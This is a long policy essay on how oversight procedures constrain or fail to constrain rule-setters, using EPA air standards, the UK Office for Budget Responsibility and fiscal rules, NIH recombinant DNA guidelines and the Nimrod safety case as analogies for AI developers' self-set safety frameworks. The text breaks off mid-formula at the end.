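### What gave the procedure its force

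EPA lost in 2009 because judges could compare its reasons with a legal test about health. A duty to study and explain is much weaker without such a test, as the National Environmental Policy Act shows. An Administrator who admitted that a particle limit was unsafe for children but kept it because filters are expensive would lose in court. The test leaves room for disagreement about the evidence, both honest and dishonest, but it excludes cost, the reason a regulated industry would most like the agency to use. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic considers whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, a standard that allows almost any reason for going ahead and that no court enforces.

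The health test would have done little in 2025 if EPA had been the only party able to enforce it, because the agency had turned against the limit and, like the groups that had originally sued it, wanted the limit gone. But other states and a number of health, environmental and community groups had joined the case to defend the limit, and the health groups asked the court to rule without further delay. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, because only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking it.

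The other protection came from the rule that an existing limit stays in force until EPA lawfully replaces it or a court annuls it. An unfinished review therefore helps whoever prefers the old limit. This helped health groups in 2025, but for decades it had helped the companies that emitted lead. EPA set a lead limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and kept it for thirty years, while evidence accumulated that much smaller amounts harmed children's brains. A Missouri environmental group sued over the missed reviews, a court set a deadline, and in October 2008 EPA cut the limit to 0.15.

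A developer that revises its own safety framework has no such default to overcome. A law could keep the old threshold in force until an outside body accepted the developer's reasons for loosening it, while letting the developer tighten it immediately. This would avoid the problem with lead, at least when the developer wanted to be stricter, but it would not address dangers that have no threshold yet.

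## UK budget rules: changing targets and a permanent independent forecast

The EPA both reviews the evidence on air pollution and decides where to set the limits. The UK gives these jobs to different bodies for public borrowing. The government sets its own targets for borrowing and debt, known as fiscal rules, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) judges whether the government is on course to meet them.

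Governments adopt fiscal rules because they are tempted to borrow for popular spending and leave later governments to repay the debt. The rules usually set targets for several years ahead, so they restrain a government only if someone forecasts the public finances honestly. Before 2010 the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, made the forecasts itself, so its position was much like Anthropic's when it decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

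### What the 2011 Act fixed

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave the OBR a statutory basis. The Act originally required the office to forecast the economy and the public finances at least twice a year, and to assess each time whether the government was likely to meet its main target. The OBR must publish its assumptions and has a right to the government information it needs.

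The targets are in a Charter for Budget Responsibility, not in the Act. The Treasury writes the Charter and can change it with the House of Commons' approval. It may use the Charter to guide the OBR on timing, but not to dictate the OBR's methods.

Parliament had just tried the opposite approach, putting targets for the deficit and debt into law through the Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010. The 2011 Act repealed those targets little more than a year later, after a change of government.

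Under HM Treasury's current *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) and its working agreement with the OBR, a Budget normally goes through five steps.

1. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, commissions a forecast with at least ten weeks' notice.
2. The OBR forecasts what would happen without any new policies.
3. The Treasury estimates what its new policies will cost. The OBR states whether it agrees, disagrees or has had too little time to decide.
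4. The OBR adds the policies to its forecast and publishes the result with its verdict on the targets.
5. If the government disagrees with the forecast, it must explain why to Parliament.

The OBR cannot block a Budget, comment on a policy's merits or calculate what a different policy would do. But it has stronger protection against dismissal than METR has at Anthropic. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) explains that the government needs the consent of this committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss any of the OBR's three leaders.

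### Ten sets of targets

The Institute for Government's *Fiscal rules in the UK since 1997* counts ten sets of targets, eight of them since 2010. The table lists the main ones. GDP is the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The current budget is revenue minus day-to-day spending, which excludes investment.

| In force | Main targets | What preceded the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | Borrow only to invest; keep debt at or below 40% of GDP | Financial crisis |
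| 2009–2010 | Halve the deficit in four years; debt falling in 2015–16 | Change of government |
| 2010–2014 | Current budget in surplus within five years, adjusted for the economic cycle; debt falling in 2015–16 | Forecasts that debt would start falling late |
| 2014–2015 | The same surplus within three years; debt falling in 2016–17 | General election |
| 2015–2016 | Overall surplus from 2019–20; debt falling every year | Vote to leave the EU |
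| 2016–2019 | Deficit below 2% of GDP by 2020–21, adjusted for the cycle; debt falling that year | New prime minister and an election |
| 2019–2020 | Current budget in surplus by the third year; investment below 3% of GDP | Covid-19 |
| 2021–2022 | Current budget in surplus and debt falling by the third year | Energy crisis and the 2022 mini-budget |
| 2022–2024 | Deficit no higher than 3% of GDP and debt falling, both in the fifth year | Change of government |
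| 2024– | Current budget in surplus and debt falling by 2029–30, later by the third year | Still in force |

The first set of rules lasted about twelve years, and the seven sets that began and ended between 2010 and 2024 lasted just under two years on average. By the Institute's count, governments had met or were on course to meet only 11 of the 26 rules before the current set. The Institute says that every set replaced since 2008 was replaced because at least one target could not be met. That seems too strong for the 2022 set, which a new government replaced even though the Institute's table marks all its rules as met or on course to be met.

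Some of the changes were sensible, since cutting spending to meet a borrowing target during the first Covid lockdown would have done great harm. But a chancellor can also use a bad year as an excuse to loosen a target. The 2015 rules would have lapsed only if the OBR had found a significant negative shock. Under the current Charter the chancellor decides whether to suspend the targets, but must ask the OBR how severe the shock is, justify the suspension to Parliament and present a plan for ending it.

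The chancellor's power to choose and revise the targets is the most important source of discretion in the system, according to the Economics Observatory's *What are fiscal rules and how have they worked in the UK?*. The Commons vote is a weak check on this power because a government normally has a majority. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, would rather chancellors kept the rules they have. City AM's *Made to be broken?* reports that he told MPs "my heart sinks" whenever people discuss a new set.

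### The mini-budget of September 2022

On September 23, 2022, seventeen days after taking office, Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, the largest in half a century. He cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax, reversed a rise in payroll tax and abolished the top rate of income tax. The government was also about to spend tens of billions of pounds on household and business energy bills.

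He published no OBR forecast. The office had sent him a draft on his first day and offered to update it in time for the announcement, but he did not accept. This broke no law, because the Treasury then had no duty to submit every large measure to the OBR, as the explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* confirm.

Within three days the pound had fallen to a record low of about $1.03. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds, known as gilts, rose from below 4% to more than 5% in less than a week. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to gilts. When gilt prices fell, the funds had to raise cash quickly, so they sold gilts and pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank of England began buying gilts, and by mid-October it had bought £19.3 billion of them.

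Kwarteng dropped the cut to the top rate of income tax on October 3. Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed him on October 14 and restored the rise in corporation tax. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on October 20, and in November Hunt presented a new plan with a full OBR forecast.

Hughes told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, in evidence for *The UK's fiscal framework* (2026), that the episode was a natural experiment. After the government abandoned its fiscal rules and the OBR's forecast, the extra interest investors demanded on British bonds over American and German ones rose by as much as one percentage point. He said this gap more or less disappeared, at least for a time, once the rules and the forecast were back.

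But Hunt reversed most of the tax cuts in the same weeks, and the Bank's purchases had already calmed the market, so we cannot isolate the effect of the forecast. Truss has blamed the pension funds and the Bank's supervision of them. The Bank's researchers later estimated that forced selling by the funds caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. That supports part of her case, though the mini-budget most likely set off the selling.

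A forecast would more plausibly have helped before publication, by showing Kwarteng the likely borrowing while he could still shrink the package. Publishing it might not have reassured anyone, since it would have shown much higher borrowing. No one can say how much of the one percentage point a forecast would have prevented.

### A compulsory assessment with a number in it

Two months after the mini-budget, Hughes told MPs there was a strong argument for requiring an up-to-date forecast alongside any major tax and spending announcement outside an emergency (Dunton, 2022, *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget*). A new government made this a legal requirement in the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, often called the fiscal lock. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the Commons, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast and an assessment.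 If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and publish its own report on the cost as soon as it reasonably can.

The Act lets the Charter define a significant measure, and the Charter sets the threshold at 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, or roughly £30 billion today. The OBR adds up costs and savings separately, so a £35 billion tax cut triggers the lock even if the chancellor pays for it by raising other taxes by £35 billion, whereas a £20 billion cut matched by £20 billion of other taxes does not. All measures since the last forecast count together, so a chancellor cannot avoid the lock by announcing a large package in pieces.

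The procedure is set out in an Act of Parliament, but a government could triple the 1% threshold that triggers it with one vote in the Commons, after publishing a draft of the new Charter 28 days before laying it before Parliament. The government would probably look terrible if it did this, and fear of embarrassment may do more than the law to keep the threshold at 1%.

Temporary responses to an emergency are exempt if the government intends them to end within two years. The exemption is necessary because a chancellor facing a pandemic cannot wait ten weeks. The Treasury has to explain why the situation is an emergency, and the OBR can still produce a report if it reasonably disagrees. Even when the exemption does not apply, the OBR can only publish a report, not block a measure. A chancellor could still announce tax cuts like those of 2022, but doing so without asking the OBR first would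 now break the law.

### Better forecasts, higher debt

There is fairly good evidence that the OBR reduced bias in official forecasts. In the first decade of fiscal rules, when the Treasury seemed likely to miss its rule of borrowing only to invest, it changed how it assessed the rule. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) note a common view that the Treasury also adjusted its forecasts to produce the results it wanted. Hughes told the Lords that the OBR's forecasts have been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's were. He ran the OBR, but others can check his claim against the review of forecasting errors it publishes every year.

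The improvement applies mainly to the first three years of each forecast. Further ahead, the OBR has been too optimistic about productivity, and governments have usually spent more than they told the OBR they would. Hughes said governments tend to plan for very slow growth in spending and then add £10 billion, £20 billion or £30 billion when they have to divide the money between departments. Chancellors have often set their targets for the fourth or fifth year, where the forecasts are least reliable.

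The office has also faced political pressure. The Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016) found that a minister had asked for non-factual changes to an OBR forecast document. The committee thought the request had done little or no damage.

It is harder to show that a watchdog restrains governments. Curtice and colleagues cite studies across many countries in which effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent watchdog, reduce government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. They calculate that this would save the UK £37 billion to £55 billion a year. This estimate combines the effects of the rules and the watchdog, and it applies the reduction to all government debt. Countries that already manage their finances carefully may also be more willing to create a watchdog, which would make watchdogs look more effective than they are.

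British debt has risen in almost every year since 2010. In *headroom on the headroom*, Davies (2026) argues that fiscal policy has produced much worse results since the OBR began, and that the office is partly responsible. Sir Robert Chote, its first permanent chair, conceded in evidence for the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) that the public finances were worse when he left than when he arrived. He pointed to outside shocks and noted that nobody can observe what would have happened without the OBR. The lack of a comparison weakens Davies's argument and also prevents the OBR's defenders from proving theirs.

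### Policy aimed at the target

Headroom is the margin by which a forecast meets a target. In October 2024 the government had £9.9 billion of headroom. By March 2025 the OBR's forecast, before any new measures, showed a shortfall of £4.1 billion. The government announced cuts to welfare and other spending, and headroom returned to £9.9 billion.

The procedure clearly changed a decision here, though not obviously for the better. The Intergenerational Foundation's *Fiscal rules* (2025) argues that the welfare cuts followed no clear plan for reform and would hurt vulnerable people to recover an arbitrary sum five years away. The government later abandoned most of the cuts under pressure from its own MPs.

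Chancellors can also meet a target by borrowing more now and promising higher taxes or lower spending in the year when the target applies. Chote described the typical Budget this way, as "virtue but not yet". His example was fuel duty, which governments keep planning to raise with inflation but never do. The OBR has to include the planned rises in its forecast because the law does not allow it to consider alternative policies. The OBR has pointed out the pattern many times, but it has continued.

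A rolling target, which always applies a set number of years ahead, makes this easier. Suppose debt is 90% of GDP, and the government forecasts 92% next year, 94% the year after and 93.9% in the third year. It meets a target for debt to be falling in the third year. A year later debt has reached 92%, and the government forecasts 94%, 96% and 95.9%, so it passes again. After ten years of this, debt is 110% of GDP and the government has never missed its target. *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, 2026) identifies this flaw in the current debt rule. But with a target for one fixed year, a shock just before the deadline can force sudden cuts. Governments missed every deficit target tied to a particular year.

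Andy King, a former member of the OBR's leadership, told the Lords that politicians treat headroom as "a war chest", spending it when a forecast improves and changing the rules when a bad shock arrives. The Institute for Fiscal Studies also describes this pattern. Debt therefore rises after each shock and does not come back down. King estimated that if a shock adds 10% of GDP to debt once a decade, debt has to fall by about 1% of GDP in each of the other years to return to where it started.

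Small margins also make policy unstable, because every forecast moves a little at random. Davies argues that most of the resulting adjustment falls on investment, since a government can delay a railway more easily than it can dismiss nurses. He was responding to Meg Hillier, the Treasury Committee's chair, who said in the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) that such thin margins result from chancellors' decisions, not from overreach by the OBR. Chancellors do choose the margins, but a single pass mark gives them a reason to aim just above it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies has proposed replacing the pass-or-fail rules with "fiscal traffic lights" that would show several measures at once.

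The Institute for Government's *Strengthening the UK's fiscal framework* accuses successive governments of gaming their rules but concludes that the UK is better off with rules than without them.

The October 2026 Budget is a partial counterexample to the gaming of budget rules. Conflict in the Middle East had raised the cost of government debt, and the new chancellor, John Healey, let headroom on the current budget fall from more than £20 billion to £15 billion instead of raising taxes broadly to restore it. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) argued that a buffer is meant to be used this way. Without any spare headroom, he would have had a harder choice.

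Healey also handled the OBR differently from Kwarteng. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the office gave him an assessment on July 20, as he took over, and he gave it more than ten weeks' notice of the Budget. The fiscal lock may have encouraged this, but the memory of what happened to Kwarteng would have too.

### Changes to the OBR in 2025 and 2026

On November 26, 2025, a technical error let people open the OBR's forecast before the chancellor delivered her Budget. Hughes resigned the following Monday. The Treasury now publishes the OBR's market-sensitive documents on the government's main website. The government took more than six months to nominate a successor, Jonathan Haskel, whom the Treasury Committee approved in July 2026.

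The OBR had 52 staff and a budget of £6 million. Curtice and colleagues link the error to these small resources. They also object that the OBR must negotiate its funding with the Treasury, the department it scrutinises. The Charter promises funding at least three years ahead, which reduces the Treasury's leverage, but the Treasury still sets the amount. Curtice and colleagues want Parliament to set it instead.

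The government also reduced how often the OBR must formally assess it against its targets. Since 2026 this has been required only once a year, although the OBR still forecasts twice a year. The change needed a new Charter and an amendment to the 2011 Act, which the OBR lists as section 254 of the Finance Act 2026. Ministers, citing the International Monetary Fund, said that fewer assessments would make policy more stable. According to Hansard's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the minister began closing the Commons debate on the new Charter fifteen minutes after opening it, and MPs approved it without a formal vote.

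A Liberal Democrat MP relayed a concern that the change looked like a way to reduce scrutiny. The Conservative spokesman pointed out that in spring 2025 the OBR had halved its growth forecast for the year. Under the change, the OBR would not formally judge the targets after such a downgrade until the next Budget. Anyone can still compare the spring forecast with the targets, so the public loses little information. A chancellor has less reason to rush out cuts like those of March 2025, but can also ignore a real deterioration for longer.

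The welfare cap, a separate limit on some benefit spending, shows how much the timing of an assessment can weaken a target. The Institute for Government's *Current UK fiscal rules* reports that the government is on course to exceed the cap by £3 billion in 2029–30. The government does not have to act on this, because the formal assessment takes place only at the first Budget of each parliament.

In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform of the OBR but recommended an additional ten-year forecast, so that governments could show the later benefits of investment. Whether governments met their targets would still depend on the existing five-year forecast. City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change* reports that two of the OBR's leaders, David Miles and Tom Josephs, had warned that a ten-year horizon would be "less credible".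 The OBR's record in the fourth and fifth years of its current forecasts supports their warning.

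## Recombinant DNA research: safety levels relaxed through a standing review committee

British governments usually changed their borrowing targets because they were about to miss them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, seems to have had a better reason to relax its safety rules for genetic engineering from 1979 on. Within a few years, most biologists came to believe that the work was much safer than they had feared. NIH made the changes through a set procedure that included public notice and advice from a standing committee. But many of the committee's members came from the field it oversaw, where researchers found the rules burdensome.

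### Asilomar and the first guidelines

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, and some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that spread disease. No one had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

A panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that NIH create an advisory committee, and that experts meet to discuss the risks. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They recommended matching each experiment's safeguards to its hypothetical risk, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for Congress.

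In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). At first they applied only to NIH-supported research, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

The guidelines used two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Biological containment meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had been grown in laboratories for decades. The guidelines assigned containment levels to types of experiment and banned some experiments. These classifications worked as thresholds, since they determined which safeguards a researcher needed.

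The national committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), advised NIH on the rules. Universities and other institutions also had local biosafety committees, but researchers did not want these to second-guess their experiments and preferred that NIH make the decisions.

### Two and a half years without a revision

Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, had expected to revise the guidelines often, but they contained no procedure for doing so. As a result, they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years, Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He thought they clearly needed revision within six months.

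The molecular biologists who drafted the safety guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who thought the E. coli strain K-12 was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. The biologists' first mistake was therefore to exaggerate the danger of their own work.

In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on K-12 and similar bacteria. The RAC proposed a revision in September, and new guidelines took effect in January 1979 after two public hearings, a second draft and 170 letters from the public. Meanwhile, members of Congress had introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. Fredrickson later estimated that the subject had taken up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978.

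The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, discusses the delay in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks the lack of a clear process for revising the first guidelines did more harm than their strictness. Without such a process, people could mistake a proposal to change the guidelines for an attempt to violate them.

NIH issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental study that the National Environmental Policy Act might require, because it feared that scientists would stop honouring the voluntary agreement made at Asilomar. In May 1977 opponents filed two lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and the other to stop an experiment designed to measure its risks. In March 1978 a court allowed the experiment to proceed, finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the possible consequences.

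Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, who led that experiment, put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12, then exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice did not become infected, although some forms of the purified DNA could infect mice when researchers injected them. The result was reassuring about one virus in one type of bacterium, but it could not rule out every other danger.

Fredrickson also observed that the rules agreed at Asilomar had made it harder to find out what the risks were. A strict limit can last longer than it should if it restricts the research that would show it is unnecessary.

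### How NIH could change the rules

The new guidelines included a procedure for revising them, which Johnson describes.

1. NIH published a proposed change at least 30 days before a RAC meeting.
2. The RAC discussed the proposal and any public comments in an open session, then made a recommendation.
3. The director of NIH reviewed the recommendation and made the final decision, which NIH published.

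The director also had to find that a change presented "no significant risk to health or the environment", a standard that is still in the guidelines. The standard contains no number, so the director had to decide how much risk was significant. But it put the burden of proof on people who wanted looser rules, and they could not meet that burden just by showing that the existing rules were inconvenient.

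The director could use the same steps to change the procedure itself, so it had little formal protection against change. But researchers had a strong reason to follow the guidelines because NIH could withdraw their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his ability to win new ones for three years.

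The government also changed who gave the advice. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, took over the director's power to appoint RAC members. In December 1978 the committee gained fourteen new members, six of whom were not biologists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar meeting, was among the scientists who protested because they feared laypeople would not understand the science.

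### From strict containment to exemption

NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. The main changes were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and added the revision procedure |
| January 1980 | Reduced physical containment for many experiments with K-12, and let many researchers notify only their local committee |
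| November 1980 | Reduced containment for experiments with other host cells and simplified notification again |
| July 1981 | Exempted most research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the remaining rules mandatory, with advance review of certain experiments by NIH or a local committee |

The July 1981 exemption could have covered up to about 80% of studies, the share that used K-12. NIH did not revise its first guidelines for two and a half years, but over the next two and a half years it went from regulating most of the field to exempting most of it.

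### The vote on a voluntary code

In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had helped organise the Asilomar meeting six years earlier. A working group of the RAC opposed making the rules voluntary, but in September the full committee drafted a proposal based partly on Baltimore's ideas. The draft would also have replaced the bans on certain experiments with warnings.

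NIH published the committee's draft for comment in December, along with an alternative from Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for her version, and NIH adopted it.

This is the best evidence that the procedure changed a decision. If the committee could have put its September draft into effect immediately, the guidelines might have become voluntary. The notice period and the second meeting gave members time to consider another option. Johnson does not explain what changed their minds, so the delay may have mattered less than the working group's arguments or outside pressure.

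### Better knowledge or fewer burdens for researchers?

Walters, who gives the favourable account, thinks scientists were right to be cautious when they had no firm basis for estimating the danger, and right to relax the rules when the research turned out to pose no unique hazards. He estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most. He also credits the committee's open meetings, its broader membership after 1978 and the independence that Fredrickson gave it.

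*Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright's comparison of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, emphasises power and economic interests. Wright describes corporations, scientists and other groups competing for control of a valuable technology. She also questions how scientists reached their consensus on safety. In her account, scientists at meetings such as the Falmouth workshop concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic and examined other hazards, including those to laboratory workers, less thoroughly.

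Events in the two countries give her argument some support. Britain's advisory committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. After that, Britain relaxed its rules too, as deregulation and international competition became more important.

Walters also notes that several industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. The timing alone doesn't show whether they did so because they all had the same new evidence or because each feared losing research and industry to the others.

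The people who sought the changes often stood to benefit from them. The proposal that led to the July 1981 exemption came from representatives of local biosafety committees, whose institutions carried out the research. The RAC also advised companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly on large-scale production, and Fredrickson was pleased that it had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory. Preventing delays may have been useful, but it doesn't measure how well a committee protects safety.

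On balance, the evidence about K-12 gave NIH good reason to relax the rules, even if scientists also wanted this for their own convenience. But the outcome is much weaker evidence that the RAC would have resisted researchers if the work had proved more dangerous than expected. In the earlier model of drift and bias, the right position moved in the direction researchers already preferred, so even a heavily biased committee could have reached it.

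The favourable accounts also come from people with a stake in the committee's reputation, since Fredrickson ran NIH and Walters sat on the RAC. Walters nevertheless sees good theoretical reasons for an agency other than the funder to oversee research in future. NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold grants, but it also wanted the research it paid for to succeed.

### Reviewers from the field they review

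Critics called the arrangement self-regulation. In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, Hammond (2020) describes the RAC as the centrepiece of that system and notes that its safety experts came mainly from universities.

A committee without such experts would have struggled to judge the experiments. But the first drafters had overestimated the danger because their expertise was too narrow. Adding specialists in infection helped correct that mistake without giving the decision to people who knew nothing about the science. It did not address researchers' shared interest in fewer restrictions. Members from outside biology could raise that concern, but they were too few to outvote the scientists.

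Local committees have the same problem. Under the guidelines in NIH (2024), each needs at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review projects that they work on or have a direct financial interest in. But on a committee of five, the three insiders could outvote the two outsiders.

The conflict rule is weaker for companies that follow the guidelines voluntarily. Unlike the unaffiliated members, their employees may review a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they do not work on it.

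### The national committee turns to gene therapy

By about 1982 the RAC had largely finished its original job, and it turned to gene therapy, which tries to treat disease by putting genetic material into patients. A working group chaired by Walters wrote review criteria in 1984 and 1985, and researchers carried out the first authorised gene transfer into a patient in 1990. The RAC reviewed proposals in public, while the FDA, which also had to approve them, did so in private.

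As the FDA gained expertise, the two reviews increasingly overlapped. According to a later NIH notice, NIH proposed in July 1996 to abolish the RAC and leave approval to the FDA. The American Society for Microbiology and others objected. NIH then kept the committee but proposed in the Federal Register (1996) to cut it from 25 members to 15. The smaller committee would discuss novel experiments in public but would not approve individual trials.

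In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His death increased concern about researchers' financial interests, but NIH later reduced the committee's role further. In April 2019 it stopped requiring researchers to submit gene therapy plans. NIH pointed out that only about 20% of the plans sent to local committees had gone through public review. A successor committee first met that December.

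Under the 2024 guidelines, the director must still invite comments on major changes, publish a response and apply the "no significant risk" standard. But the director no longer has to first consult an advisory committee, whose outside experts once helped apply that standard.

### A replacement for the guidelines

Local committees have remained in place through all these changes. Since June 2025 they have had to post their meeting minutes online, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Outsiders can now see more of how the committees make decisions.

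In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover naturally occurring human pathogens and other biological hazards as well as genetically modified organisms, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. Institutions would have to publish their incident reports, including reports of minor incidents that they do not have to send to NIH.

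The changes listed in a table from NIH (2026) would make some decisions easier. Unlike under the current rules, a single committee member could approve certain lower-risk experiments. Local committees could reduce containment for moderately dangerous agents without asking NIH. For the most dangerous agents, NIH would have to approve the first request to lower containment, but local committees could then approve work under the conditions it had accepted. Some microbiologists had suggested going further by giving local safety officers more power in place of NIH approval for certain experiments, according to a meeting summary from NIH (2026).

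The draft has no procedure for amending the policy itself. The 1976 guidelines also lacked one, which delayed changes to them. NIH could still ask for public comments, as it did on this draft until October 19, but the policy would not require it to. NIH planned to release a final version in autumn 2026 (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026). None appears to have come out by early December, so the existing guidelines and their amendment procedure still apply.

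## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety review completed on paper

The NIH committee argued over its rules in open meetings and once changed its mind from one meeting to the next. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) also had a review procedure for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft, with an independent adviser and a formal acceptance at the end, but the adviser approved reports it had not read. In 2006, a fire on a Nimrod that the procedure should have prevented killed fourteen people.

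### Arguing that a system is safe

The procedure centred on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions in which they hold. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the annual chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million.

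The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. Everyone is supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds. The developer must explain why the test results mean the risk is acceptable, not just list the completed tests. A regulator can therefore require a safety case permanently, even as the evidence and the acceptable level of risk change with the technology.

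Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people on July 6, 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, believed that gas had leaked when night staff restarted a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve, according to a House of Commons speech (Hansard, 1990).

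Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, and the government had successfully prosecuted its operator, Occidental, over some of the faults they found. But Hansard also records Cullen's view that this system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. He proposed that each operator write a comprehensive safety case and that the regulator keep reviewing it. Regulations made this law in 1992, and after a transition period no offshore installation could operate unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case. Barrell (1992), who ran the HSE's offshore division, observed that regulators often need a major accident before they rethink their rules.

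### The fire on XV230

The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. It set a duty to identify, assess and reduce catastrophic hazards, but let the people running each aircraft programme judge which risks were tolerable. The MOD controlled both the duty and the judgements, and it also needed the aircraft to fly.

On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All fourteen people on board died.

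Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the loss for two years and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding another to it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004, while the MOD was still working on the Nimrod safety case, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

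### Three organisations, three signatures

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, which were supposed to find and assess the hazards. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the MOD and its adviser the impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. An honest list of the unfinished work could still have prompted someone to finish it. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

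QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified what this role involved, and it sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. Its staff did not ask intelligent questions or check whether BAE had given evidence that it had reduced the risks. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, which broke the relevant regulations and standards.

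The MOD's Nimrod team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, with too little supervision. The team accepted BAE's reports without reading them carefully. It then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open, including H73, the one that proved fatal. It rated H73 as "Tolerable", and the procedure led to no changes.

On paper, a dangerous mistake had to get past three organisations. If each had independently missed a fatal hazard 20% of the time, all three would have missed it only 0.8% of the time. But a reviewer who does not read the report adds no protection, so if only one organisation checks properly, the chance of missing the hazard stays close to 20%. The extra signatures may even have increased the danger, because each organisation could assume that another had checked properly.

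The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew the aircraft best, but none of them helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings in the work and apologised.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a form to fill in.

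Thirty years is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a fleet has a constant yearly chance p of a certain kind of accident. The chance that it gets through thirty years without one is:

(1 − p)^30

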